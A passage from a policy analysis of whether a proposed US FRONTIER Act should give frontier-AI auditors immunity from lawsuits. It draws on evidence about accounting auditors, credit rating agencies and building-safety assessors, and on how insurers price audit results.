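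Immunity protects the $10 million and leaves only the license at risk. The auditor's spending falls to $0.18 million, and the average yearly loss rises by $2.4 million. The auditor's shortage of money had already added $13.3 million to that loss. Immunity reduces care by less than it seems to, because a judgment-proof auditor was already taking little care.

The license matters more than the threat of lawsuits. An auditor with no license to lose would do no work, even if victims could take everything it owned. But a license makes an auditor careful only if it expects to lose the license after a failure. If the auditor thinks the government would revoke the license after only half of all disasters, it has $40 million at stake even with lawsuits, and it again does no work. Enforcement varies from year to year. According to *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws*,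 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced 17 actions against audit firms in 2023 and seven in 2024, then publicly started none in 2025, when its enforcement activity of all kinds was the lowest in ten years.

The sudden stop at $50 million comes from the formula. If the first few tests caught most faults, even a poor auditor would have a reason to run them.

In the model, the auditor also pays whenever it misses the fault, even after competent work. Shavell shows that negligence law gives a stronger incentive, because someone who takes proper care is not liable. The small auditor would still choose to do less work under that rule. Proper work would cost it about $3.06 million, counting the small remaining risk to its license, while doing $0.34 million of work and accepting the risk would cost it $1.34 million on average.

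An accounting firm with the same license and $400 million to lose in court would do the job properly, because its cheapest careless option costs $3.22 million on average. If Congress made that firm immune, it would spend only $0.18 million, like the small auditor, and the yearly chance of disaster would rise from 0.1% to 1.7%. In this model, immunity removes nearly all the care taken by an auditor that could have paid a lot in damages, but has little effect on one that could hardly have paid anyway.

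### What the model leaves out

Insurers could make an auditor more careful than the table suggests. The small auditor's $20 million policy isn't part of its stake because the insurer pays that money. If the insurer could see how much testing the auditor did and price the policy to match, the auditor would act as if it had $90 million at stake. It would spend $0.59 million, and the yearly chance of disaster would be 1.1%. If the insurer can't see the work, the policy gives the auditor no reason to do more of it. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion about laws that require insurance in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Such laws tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't. An immune auditor would have little reason to buy cover for catastrophes, so it would lose this supervision as well.

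Auditors who cannot be sued can still lose clients when their reputation suffers. *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2016) cites evidence from two countries where auditors face little or no legal liability. In Germany, KPMG lost clients at a significantly higher rate after a fraud came to light at ComROAD, a company it audited. In Japan, a quarter of the clients of PricewaterhouseCoopers' affiliate left after an accounting failure at Kanebo. A federal judge made a similar point when he rejected a claim that an accounting firm had helped a bank commit fraud. "An accountant's greatest asset is its reputation for honesty," he wrote, and two years of fees could not make up for losing it.

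In Rothenberg's own mathematical model, lawsuits can make audits worse. When only its reputation is at stake, the auditor works hard because clients would conclude from a failure that it lacks ability. Once the law sets a minimum standard and damages for falling below it, the auditor can choose to fall below it, saving the cost of the work and sometimes paying the damages. If the damages are low, it may do less work than it would with no liability. This result is theoretical, and Rothenberg notes earlier evidence that lawsuits motivate large audit firms more than reputation does. Still, the model suggests that liability is a poor way to make a judgment-proof auditor careful, because such an auditor can pay only small sums.

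The model also assumes that the auditor doesn't care whether anyone gets hurt. Real auditors have professional standards and consciences, and some AI evaluators are nonprofits founded by people worried about the risks. Such a nonprofit would probably spend far more than $0.18 million on testing, with or without immunity.

### Fewer warnings

Accounting offers the best evidence on how real auditors respond to protection from lawsuits, partly because their mistakes eventually show. An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for another year must add a "going-concern" warning to the audit report. If a company files for bankruptcy without such a warning, its auditor either missed the danger or kept quiet about it.

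The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for shareholders to bring class-action suits against auditors and limited the damages an auditor would owe to its share of the blame. *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan 2001) examined the last audit report before bankruptcy for 383 public companies that failed between 1991 and 1998. After allowing for each company's size and financial condition, it found that auditors were less likely to warn that a company might fail after the Act than before it, even though the Act also wrote the duty to consider such warnings into law. *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger 2001), a summary for accountants, reports that auditors gave fewer warnings to failing companies that showed little financial stress, where they had more room for judgment.

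*Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) found the same pattern among 1,871 companies in financial trouble, whether or not they went bankrupt. Auditors were less likely to issue warnings in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000. *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) studied 694 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001, and found that the drop in warnings was especially large at the Big 6, the six largest accounting firms of the time. The invented $400 million firm behaves the same way, because the richest auditors have the most to gain from protection.

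These studies share a serious weakness, however. The Act covered every auditor of American public companies at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The drop in warnings may have had several causes, since all the major American firms had become limited liability partnerships (LLPs) in 1994, which protected their partners' savings, and other things also changed during the 1990s.

The strongest evidence that liability protection changes what auditors report comes from differences between US states. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, found that auditors were more likely to warn about distressed clients from states where outsiders could sue auditors more easily. They also studied two states that suddenly cut auditors' liability: California in 1992, the year of the *Bily* decision, and New Jersey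 in 1995, when the state narrowed the broad duty its high court had created in 1983. In both states, auditors became less likely to give warnings, compared with auditors of similar companies elsewhere.

Other research on state rules supports the same conclusion. *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (2012) used 3,107 observations of property insurers' claim reserves and concluded that state liability rules affect auditors' behavior. *What happens when auditors are sued?*, from Temple University's Fox School of Business, describes work by Barbara Su and her coauthors, who found that auditors produced better audits where they faced a higher risk of lawsuits, and that their clients had better access to loans.

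Fewer warnings do not always mean worse audits, because many warnings are false alarms. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* found that only 16.8% of 2,921 companies that received their first warning between 1999 and 2015 went bankrupt within a year. Auditors also fail to warn of about half of all bankruptcies, according to earlier research cited in *There's No Place Like Home*. The two studies of bankrupt companies avoid the false-alarm problem, since every company in them failed, but they have no control group. The state comparison has one, but many of its distressed companies probably survived. No single study here shows both that protection caused the drop in warnings and that the missing warnings would have been right.

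### Studies that found little or no harm

Britain first allowed limited liability partnerships (LLPs) in 2001. In an ordinary partnership, if a lawsuit costs more than the firm owns, all the partners must make up the difference from their own savings, whereas in an LLP only the careless partners must. Some audit firms converted and others didn't, so researchers could compare the two groups within one country.

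Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, compared 38 audit firms that converted to limited liability with 57 that didn't, using 392,987 audits from 1999 to 2008. The firms that converted did not become significantly more likely to give clean opinions. In the 60,968 audits with enough data to check, their clients didn't make greater use of unusual accounting adjustments, which can make profits look higher. Audit fees and the number of clients didn't change significantly either, so clients apparently saw no decline in the auditors' work.

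Converted firms did move toward riskier clients. The share of their fees from publicly traded companies, whose audits attract more lawsuits, rose by about 2.7 percentage points.

This is reassuring, but an LLP protects its partners much less than auditor immunity would. The firm's money is still at risk, and so are the careless partner's savings. Converting to an LLP can make partners more careful with their own audits, because careful work now keeps their savings safe, but it also gives them less reason to check their colleagues' work. Lennox and Li suggest that these effects may offset each other.

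Lennox and Li contrast their result with a study of Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004. In that study, unlimited partnerships were more likely to give critical opinions than audit corporations, whose legal form protects the savings of even careless partners. The FRONTIER Act's immunity is closer to the Chinese corporation's protection, because it protects the party that did the careless work. Lennox and Li add that China's weaker institutions might also explain the difference.

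A more recent American study, *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (Mayberry, Park and Zhang, 2024), examined what happened when states adopted or rejected the audit interference rule, which limits an auditor's ability to defend itself by blaming its client's carelessness. According to a summary from Temple University's Fox School of Business (2025), the study used data from 2000 to 2015 and counted restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Restatements became less common when a state rejected the rule, which left clients with more of the legal risk. They did not change significantly when a state adopted it and auditors bore more of the risk. The effects were strongest among large companies and those at greater risk of lawsuits. Clients that bore more risk also paid higher audit fees, which suggests they were buying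 more thorough audits.

This is the best evidence against the view that audits work only if auditors can be held liable. It also suggests that a developer presumption like Ohio's would do more damage than the FRONTIER Act's immunity, which leaves developers open to lawsuits. However, the rule only changes how auditors and clients divide the blame, so auditors in every state still faced substantial liability. Companies also make the errors in their own accounts, so it is not surprising that their own liability affects those errors more than their auditors' liability does.

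### Defensive warnings

Lawsuits can also make an auditor cautious in ways that help nobody. Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and most charge the borrowers they rate. After their high ratings on mortgage investments proved badly wrong in the financial crisis, Congress increased their liability in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Investors previously had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. The Act let them sue if the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation, and it made it easier for the SEC to penalize agencies.

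*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang) examined 26,625 rating announcements for American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012. For companies in similar financial condition, the odds of a rating below investment grade, which marks a bond as risky, were 1.19 times as high after the act passed. The odds of a false warning, meaning such a rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high, which made one about 14 percentage points more likely.

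Investors seem to have noticed. Before the law, bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade, and afterward by 0.65%. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. The agencies were giving more bad news, but investors learned less from each piece of it.

Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to a one-sided penalty. An agency that rates a company too highly may be sued when the company fails, but it is unlikely to be sued for a rating that was too low. So the agency protects itself by lowering ratings, whatever its analysts have found, and investors then discount the downgrades.

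The raw share of false warnings fell from 45% of announcements to 39% as the economy recovered. The increase appears only after the researchers adjust for companies' finances and market conditions, which is difficult with so large a recession in the data. Because the law covered all the agencies at once, the researchers compared industries. They found the change concentrated where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had a small market share, and where Moody's and Standard & Poor's therefore had more to lose. The results also held under looser definitions of a false warning. The study doesn't cover ratings of mortgage investments, the kind that had failed worst, so it can't show whether the new liability improved those.

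Later papers found that Dodd-Frank also affected companies and investors. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the act, compared with similar unrated companies. *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2019) found that companies became less likely to seek a third rating and that investors reacted less to third ratings.

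In *Collateral Damage*, Jiu, Lin and colleagues studied American court rulings that let more outsiders sue financial auditors. Auditors became stricter about accounting adjustments, and their clients turned to changing real business decisions to raise reported profits, which a company can do by delaying research or maintenance. Similarly, if an auditor became very strict about an AI developer's released products, the developer might shift its riskiest work to models it uses only internally, unless the audit covered those too.

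An AI auditor that victims can sue has the same one-sided incentive as a rating agency. Victims may sue it for approving a dangerous model, but users who lose access to a safe one are unlikely to sue. The wrongful 45-day suspension described earlier would still cost the developer about $600 million, more than half the loss in the hypothetical disaster. Regulators would also learn to discount frequent defensive warnings, as investors did with downgrades.

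But the developer still pays the auditor, which encourages leniency. Where a missed fault could kill dozens of people, some excess caution is probably justified. The rating evidence is a reason to make auditors liable for skipping tests rather than for every bad outcome. Negligence law does roughly this when courts can recognize careful work.

### How far this applies to AI disasters

The accounting studies are a fair guide to the direction of the effect but a poor guide to its size. They drew on hundreds of bankruptcies, while the disasters that would trigger the FRONTIER Act's immunity should be very rare. With only its license at stake, the hypothetical auditor does almost no work and faces a 1.7% yearly chance of disaster, but it still has about an 85% chance of getting through ten years without one. During that time, its record would look as clean to clients as a careful auditor's. Lawsuits,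 reputation and the threat of losing a license after a disaster would all be weaker deterrents than they are in accounting, because they all depend on a failure happening.

Even in accounting, results are weak evidence of the quality of the work. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that audit opinions were extraordinarily accurate, even though PCAOB inspectors reported deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined. Most companies' accounts are probably sound whether or not the auditor checks them properly. Most AI models probably won't cause a catastrophe in a given year either, so inspecting an auditor's files will reveal more about its work than waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

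A going-concern warning also depends more on the auditor's frankness than on effort, because the auditor usually has the company's figures already and must decide whether to say something unwelcome. The drop in warnings after 1995 therefore shows that auditors became less willing to speak up, but not how much testing they would have skipped. For AI, the evidence probably applies better to the assessor's final opinion than to its laboratory work. It could even understate the effect on that opinion, because the drop was among companies whose condition left the auditor room for judgment, and deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk leaves far more room than a balance sheet does.

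The change in the law would also be larger than the ones researchers have studied, since even the 1995 Act did not bar negligence claims altogether. But auditors would still have a reason to take care, because the immunity doesn't cover smaller harms. If a careless audit let a model cause $200 million of damage, the owners could still sue the auditor, and $200 million is more than enough to bankrupt the hypothetical auditor. Many of the checks that would catch a $200 million fault, such as testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, would also catch a $1 billion fault. Immunity would weaken tests more if they matter only for the largest disasters, such as those for biological weapons.

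The effect would also depend on the type of auditor. A small nonprofit with $10 million would probably take about as much care as before, because its reasons for being careful have little to do with lawsuits. A large accounting firm that moved into AI auditing would behave more like the Big 6 in the 1990s, which had the most to lose from lawsuits and cut their warnings the most. To protect small auditors while keeping large firms careful, Congress could cap damages at a multiple of the auditor's assets instead of barring negligence claims.

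Cutting the cost of testing might make a small auditor more careful than the threat of lawsuits would. In the model, if testing cost half as much, an auditor immune from lawsuits would test enough to cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1.7% to 0.8%. Letting victims sue the auditor again, without lowering the cost of testing, would cut it only to 1.4%. Auditors might lower that cost by automating their procedures wherever feasible, as Brundage and colleagues want them to.

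## Does protection bring more auditors into the market?

Protection from lawsuits may keep some auditors in a market, but there is little evidence that it attracts many new ones. When building inspectors in Britain and Australia could not insure their work, governments helped them keep working without taking away anyone's right to sue. In AI auditing, a shortage of skilled people and paying clients seems to limit supply more than fear of lawsuits.

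### How liability keeps a firm out

Liability can keep a firm out of the market even if nobody sues it, because an auditor often needs insurance before it can take on work. A licensing body may require professional indemnity insurance, as Queensland did for its building certifiers, and large clients commonly require it in their contracts. If insurers won't cover the risk, a small firm has to turn the work down or risk the whole business.

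The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it in July, does not require IVOs to have insurance to get a license, although the Under Secretary could probably add that requirement by regulation. So an uninsured IVO could get a license, and developers would decide whether to hire it.

Professional indemnity policies are "claims-made". As PwC's *Strengthening the professional indemnity insurance environment for building industry professionals in Queensland* (2019) explains, the policy in force when someone makes a claim pays for it, not the one in force when the professional made the mistake. Suppose an AI auditor signs an attestation in 2027 and a disaster leads to a claim in 2030. The auditor needs a policy in 2030 that covers AI work. If its insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2029, the 2027 work becomes uninsured, and the auditor can't raise its fee for that work afterward.

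Policyholders must also tell the insurer promptly about anything that might lead to a claim, and most policies exclude problems that the policyholder knew about before the policy began. An AI auditor that noticed a strange test result, decided it was harmless and didn't report it could lose its cover. A firm that stops auditing needs "run-off" cover for claims that arrive later, and firms usually buy several years of it.

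Policies usually cap the total payout as well as the payout on each claim. Most also exclude extra liability that the professional accepted by contract. If an AI auditor promised to reimburse all of a developer's losses, its insurer would pay only what the auditor would have owed without that promise.

### Can an AI auditor buy a policy in 2026?

No insurer appears to have published a policy for auditors of frontier models, so people outside the insurance industry can't say what one would cost. An AI auditor can probably buy the same errors and omissions insurance as software consultants and security testers, but it may not cover the harms that matter most.

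American errors and omissions policies often exclude bodily injury and property damage, because a company's general liability policy normally covers those. But a testing firm's general liability policy can include a standard clause excluding injuries caused by mistakes in its tests or advice. An auditor with both exclusions would have no insurance for a claim by the family of the hospital patient who died. The invented auditor's $20 million policy might then cover only financial losses.

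AI exclusions could remove that cover too. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted one for professional liability policies that applies to the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone, so it could exclude a claim over a client's model even if the auditor used no AI.

The average cost of covering a catastrophe need not be high. The invented auditor's insurer would pay at most $20 million after a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year, the average cost is at most $20,000 a year, and if the chance is 1%, it is at most $200,000. But an insurer that can't tell which probability is right may refuse the risk at any price.

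### Cladding assessors in Britain

In June 2017 a fire spread through combustible cladding on Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Mortgage lenders then wanted evidence that other apartment buildings were safe. In December 2019 surveyors' and lenders' organizations introduced the EWS1, a form on which a qualified person signs an opinion about the fire risk of a building's outer walls. Outsiders rely on this opinion, as they do on an AI attestation.

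Insurers were withdrawing from fire risk at the same time. The Institute of Fire Safety Managers (IFSM) surveyed members on its register of fire risk assessors, and only six respondents had suitable cover for inspecting cladding. Some members found at renewal that their insurer had added an exclusion without warning. In June 2020 the institute told its members not to use the form. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, says blanket fire safety exclusions left many firms exposed on jobs they had already finished, which is the danger of claims-made cover.

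The trade magazine Inside Housing reported that the number of chartered fire engineers fell from 291 to 212 in the eight months after July 2020. Some apartment owners heard they might wait up to ten years for a check. A RICS spokesperson told the magazine that insurance was "the main barrier" to increasing the number of assessors.

Insurance was not the only barrier. The guidance allowed only engineers with particular qualifications to sign the part of the form that about nine in ten buildings needed. A change in official advice had also brought many more buildings into the system. The figure of 212 left out some people with equivalent qualifications.

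The government promised a state-backed insurance scheme in February 2021 but did not launch it until September 2022. A private insurer sold the policies and the state reinsured all the risk. In a statement reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2022), the minister accepted unlimited liability for the state. The Government Actuary's Department's *Enabling flat sales in high rise buildings* put the likely claims at £100 million. According to the ministry's guidance, *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance (PII) Scheme*, assessors had to pay a single premium, meet their professional body's requirements and accept audits of their work. Building owners and leaseholders could still claim for losses from a faulty survey.

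The scheme closed after 13 months. The housing ministry told Parliament that it had sold fewer policies than expected because private insurers were again offering cover, at competitive prices and on wider terms (MHCLG, *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme*, 2025). The state's maximum loss had fallen to £70 million, with claims possible until 2038. The ministry had intended premiums to cover all the scheme's costs, but with so few policies sold, taxpayers would have to cover any shortfall.

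With so few sales, the scheme probably added few assessors directly. The ministry credits government action with helping the insurance market recover, though it has an interest in saying so. The promise of state cover may have encouraged private insurers to return. Training also helped. In January 2021, RICS launched a course that prepares surveyors to assess buildings under 18 metres (*EWS Assessment Training Programme*, 2025). Lenders also came to rely less on the form.

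Britain did have a shortage of insurance, but it eased within a few years. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would continue even after a similar shortage of insurance for AI auditors had ended.

### Building certifiers in Australia

Australian building certifiers, also called building surveyors, check that construction work meets the building code. Most have worked privately since the 1990s, and many work alone. In 2014 a fire spread up the cladding of the Lacrosse tower in Melbourne. In February 2019 a tribunal awarded the owners about A$5.7 million and made the building surveyor bear 33% of it, the fire engineer 39% and the architect 25%.

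Insurers had begun to restrict cover before that ruling. In June 2018 the Australian Institute of Building Surveyors warned in *Professional Indemnity Insurance Availability* that members who could only get policies with cladding exclusions might have to stop their official work. Queensland was among the strictest states, because it required private certifiers to have a policy with no exclusions.

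PwC studied that market for the Queensland government in May and June 2019. Around 20 insurers had once covered certifiers, but by late June the brokers PwC spoke to knew of none offering new clients a policy without exclusions. Brokers put the average price of such a policy at A$100,000, compared with A$20,000 for one with exclusions. Premiums had risen by 33% to 345%. The number of license applications the state finalized fell by 24% in a year, although the number of certifiers had grown by 8.5% over the previous three years.

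These figures are rough. PwC warned that its survey was probably not representative, and the insurers' trade association refused to take part.

Insurers did not reward careful certifiers. They offered much the same terms to certifiers who had never worked with cladding as to those who had, and they seemed unaware of Queensland's recent reforms to licensing and certification. A federal license might likewise do little to lower AI auditors' premiums if insurers did not know what an auditor had to do to get one.

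The states responded by relaxing their insurance rules. On June 26, 2019, New South Wales lifted its ban on exclusions for up to 12 months, and Queensland announced a similar temporary change a week later. Victoria followed on August 12, according to the Victorian Building Authority's *VBA to accept professional indemnity insurance with exclusions*.

Certifiers could therefore keep their licenses, but they remained liable for cladding claims. *Building certifier insurance crisis*, a note by the law firm McCullough Robertson, points out that a certifier without cover would have to pay such a claim personally and might go out of business, and that a building owner could collect only what the certifier had.

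The main threat to certifiers' licenses was a requirement to carry insurance that nobody would sell. States could remove that requirement without changing anyone's right to sue. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so Congress has less reason to worry that insurers will keep auditors out of the market, unless developers require insurance in their contracts.

### The rating agencies' refusal

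Credit rating agencies are the clearest example of firms refusing to be quoted because they could be sued. Since 1982, an SEC rule had protected them from Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue a named expert over a misleading statement in an offering document. The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on July 21, 2010, repealed the rule, so agencies that agreed to appear in those documents would face the same liability as accountants.

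Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch all refused consent. SEC rules required companies selling bonds backed by pools of loans, such as car loans, to disclose the rating if the sale depended on it, but the companies could not print it without the agency's permission. Ford's finance company postponed a bond sale. On July 22 the SEC's staff wrote to Ford that it would not recommend action against the company for leaving ratings out, at first for six months. In November the staff extended the period indefinitely.

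The agencies kept rating bonds and collecting fees, however, and investors could find the ratings elsewhere. The threat of lawsuits therefore changed where ratings appeared but not how many there were. AI auditors might likewise report to the developer and the government but refuse to let the developer quote them when it sells shares.

The rating agencies' refusal worked because three firms dominated the market. The FRONTIER Act could give a few licensed IVOs similar power. If they all refused to sign opinions on the largest developers, the government would have to waive the assessments or offer better terms. Immunity would remove one reason to refuse, but the SEC resolved the rating agencies' refusal by suspending the disclosure rule, and Congress never restored the agencies' protection.

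### Choice among large accounting firms

Accounting firms have long argued that caps on damages would help smaller competitors challenge the Big Four, which audit most large companies. Countries that limited auditors' liability have seen little of this. Germany capped damages for a careless audit of a listed company at €4 million from 1998 until 2021, when it raised the cap to €16 million after the Wirecard scandal. Under the €4 million cap, the Big Four still audited nearly all of Germany's largest listed companies.

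Britain has let companies agree to limit their auditors' liability since 2008, but large listed companies have hardly used the option. In 2019 the competition regulator found that the Big Four audited 97% of the 350 largest listed companies. That concentration is weak evidence about whether caps attract more auditors, because so few companies adopted them. Lennox and Li's study of British audit firms that converted to limited liability is more useful. It found no significant change in the firms' number of clients.

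Smaller firms face other obstacles. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2003 that they lacked the staff, technical expertise, global reach and reputation that the largest companies wanted, and that lawsuits and insurance costs added to these problems. In 2008, it reported that 82% of the Fortune 1000 companies it surveyed thought they had three or fewer auditors to choose from. It saw no need for immediate action and found no agreement on proposals such as liability caps.

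A better argument for caps is that they stop large firms from failing. London Economics, a consultancy that studied the question for the European Commission in 2006, worried mainly that one huge claim could reduce the four large audit firms to three. Losing a firm would matter even more in AI auditing, which has fewer of them. But immunity from damages claims would not have prevented Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, which happened because US prosecutors charged the firm with a crime over its work for Enron and its clients left.

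### Who could audit frontier AI now

Few organizations seem able to assess a frontier developer, and most of them are small. The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behavior. METR has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers but not fees for its evaluations, so it might have to change that policy before a developer could hire it as an IVO. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, but as a government body, it is unlikely to apply for an American license.

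AVERI, where Brundage works, studies audits but does not carry them out. It had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million goal, which would fund 14 staff for two years, according to Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI's funders include Fathom, which promotes IVOs, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that uses audits.

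Brundage told Kahn that existing accounting and testing firms could move into the field. They have the money and staff, but may not be independent enough. An applicant for a license must show that it is independent of the AI industry. The accounting firm PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's products in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Anthropic's Claude to about 470,000 employees. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether firms with ties like these qualify.

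### Skills, access and clients

Few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that an AI audit requires, and AI companies often hire them away. Brundage suggests mixed teams of accountants, security testers, academics and staff from safety nonprofits. The bill would make such teams easier to build by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment. But Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would protect auditors' independence but shrink the pool of recruits, at least at first.

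Access is another barrier. When an outsider examines a developer's private information today, the developer can strongly influence when the work happens, what it covers and whether the results become public. A firm may not want to build an auditing business that depends so heavily on developers' goodwill. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove this barrier, because the largest developers would have to give their IVO access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs or risk large fines.

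Clients are scarce too. Probably about seven American companies are large enough that the bill would require them to hire an IVO: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. AVERI's budget is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, the invented auditor's $3 million would pay for six or seven people, and seven such audits would employ about 45. Yearly compliance audits of these companies and of smaller developers would add some work, but this is still a small market for a large accounting firm to enter.

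By the same figures, covering a 0.1% chance of a $20 million payout costs an average of $20,000 a year, less than a twentieth of the cost of one employee. Even at a 1% chance, the average is less than half that employee's cost. Liability could still keep auditors out of the market if insurers refused to cover them and developers wouldn't hire uninsured auditors. This could happen, because the certifiers' experience shows that insurers can withdraw quickly.

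In July 2026, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and how to ensure auditors' independence and competence. It did not name auditors' fear of lawsuits. Its analysis also quotes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic to increase the number of evaluators through published standards, a possible licensing system, government or pooled funding, and help for new organizations. The quoted passage doesn't mention protection from lawsuits, but Anthropic would be a client of these evaluators and might want to keep the right to sue them.

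### What immunity would add

The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs clients, access and written rules even if it did not give them immunity. Immunity would probably attract few small firms, because a claim for a loss below the bill's threshold could still ruin them, and such losses are probably more common than catastrophes.

If fear of one enormous judgment is keeping a large accounting or testing firm out of the market, immunity might bring it in, and one more firm would matter in a market this small. But immunity could also reduce care the most at large firms, so Congress could attract an auditor with more staff and money but less reason to use them well.

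The Government Accountability Office's first yearly report on the IVO market would be due within a year of the law's enactment, before any developer had to hire an IVO, so it could offer little evidence of whether there were enough of them. Later reports would have more data, but no period without immunity for comparison, because immunity would apply from the first license onward. To find out whether immunity had attracted any firms, the office would have to ask both those that applied and those that decided not to.

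## How does an insurer turn an audit result into a price?

An insurer can offer a discount for passing an audit only if companies that pass have fewer or smaller claims than companies that fail. The size of the discount depends mostly on how many dangerous systems the auditor passes. A pass from a strict auditor might justify 40% off the premium, compared with about 6% for a pass from a lenient one.

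### The parts of a premium

The insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the number of claims it expects in a year (the frequency) multiplied by the average cost of a claim (the severity). A buyer with a 5% yearly chance of a $1 million claim has an expected loss of $50,000. The insurer then adds its expenses, such as staff and brokers' commissions, and a charge for uncertainty and capital.

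The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. An insurer that plans for a loss ratio of 60% divides the expected loss by 0.6, so it would charge this buyer $83,333. The remaining 40% of the premium covers the insurer's expenses and profit.

An insurer charges for capital because it must hold enough of its own money to pay claims in a bad year, and its shareholders want a return on that money. Two policies with the same expected loss can therefore have very different prices. With a careful auditor, the developer in the invented case has a 0.1% yearly chance of using up its $50 million policy, so its expected loss is also $50,000. If the insurer had to hold another $10 million to cover that policy safely, and shareholders wanted 8% a year, the charge for capital alone would be $800,000, so a price of $83,333 would be far too low.

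Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula for pricing insurance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. They multiply severity, probability and the amount of AI use, then adjust for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims arriving together. They divide the result by one minus the insurer's profit margin. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the margin would have to cover them.

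An audit can supply several of these numbers. Testers who attack the system can learn how bad a failure might be, and tests under normal conditions estimate how often failures happen. The auditor can also confirm which safeguards are in place, and the insurer can give discounts for the better ones. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells both audits and insurance, and several coauthors work for insurers, so they would benefit if this approach became common.

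*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) gives more weight to what the system is allowed to do. A model that drafts research notes for a supervisor is a smaller risk than the same model approving loans or controlling machinery, even if the companies using it have the same revenue.

### What a pass is worth

In this invented example, 1,000 companies want insurance, and every claim costs $1 million. One company in five has poor controls and averages one claim every two years, or $500,000 in losses a year. The other 800 each average one claim every 20 years, or $50,000 a year.

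If the insurer can't tell the companies apart, it expects to pay $140,000 a year in claims on each. At a 60% loss ratio, it charges every company $233,000.

Now suppose a strict auditor passes 90% of the well-controlled companies and 30% of the badly controlled ones. Then 720 well-controlled companies and 60 badly controlled ones pass. Together they lose $66 million a year, an average of about $85,000 each. The 220 companies that fail lose $74 million a year, or about $336,000 each.

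A lax auditor also passes 90% of the good companies, along with 80% of the bad ones. The 880 companies that pass lose an average of about $132,000, only slightly less than all 1,000 companies do.

| Audit result | Companies | Expected loss for each | Premium at a 60% loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1,000 | $140,000 | $233,000 |
| Pass from the strict auditor | 780 | $85,000 | $141,000 |
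| Fail from the strict auditor | 220 | $336,000 | $561,000 |
| Pass from the lax auditor | 880 | $132,000 | $220,000 |
| Fail from the lax auditor | 120 | $200,000 | $333,000 |

The 40% discount for a strict pass is large but has some precedent. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

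The discount also affects who buys. Suppose a well-controlled company will pay no more than $150,000. It would buy insurance after a strict pass, but not for $233,000 without an audit or $220,000 after a lax pass. If all 800 well-controlled companies left, the insurer would have only the poorly controlled ones and would need to charge them $833,000 each. There are signs of this adverse selection, described earlier, in AI insurance. In a survey of 600 business insurance buyers, the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, found more interest in coverage among companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious failures with it.

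An insurer that mistook the lax auditor for the strict one would charge $141,000 for an expected loss of $132,000. Its loss ratio would be 93%, leaving 7 cents of each premium dollar for expenses and profit. The two auditors' certificates would look identical, so the insurer would have to find out how often each auditor gives a failing result to companies that later have claims.

An audit is worth buying for the discount alone only if it costs less than the discount. In this example, a strict pass saves a company $92,000 a year. The frontier developer in the invented case pays its auditor $4 million, so it would need a much bigger policy or a legal requirement to justify the audit.

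Insurers can also make money without audits. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that cyber insurance as a whole is profitable, which suggests that rough measures such as company size and industry work fairly well. An insurer charging everyone $233,000 would be fine as long as the lower-risk companies kept buying. But the premium would give companies no reason to improve their safeguards, because they would pay the same either way.

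### Few claims

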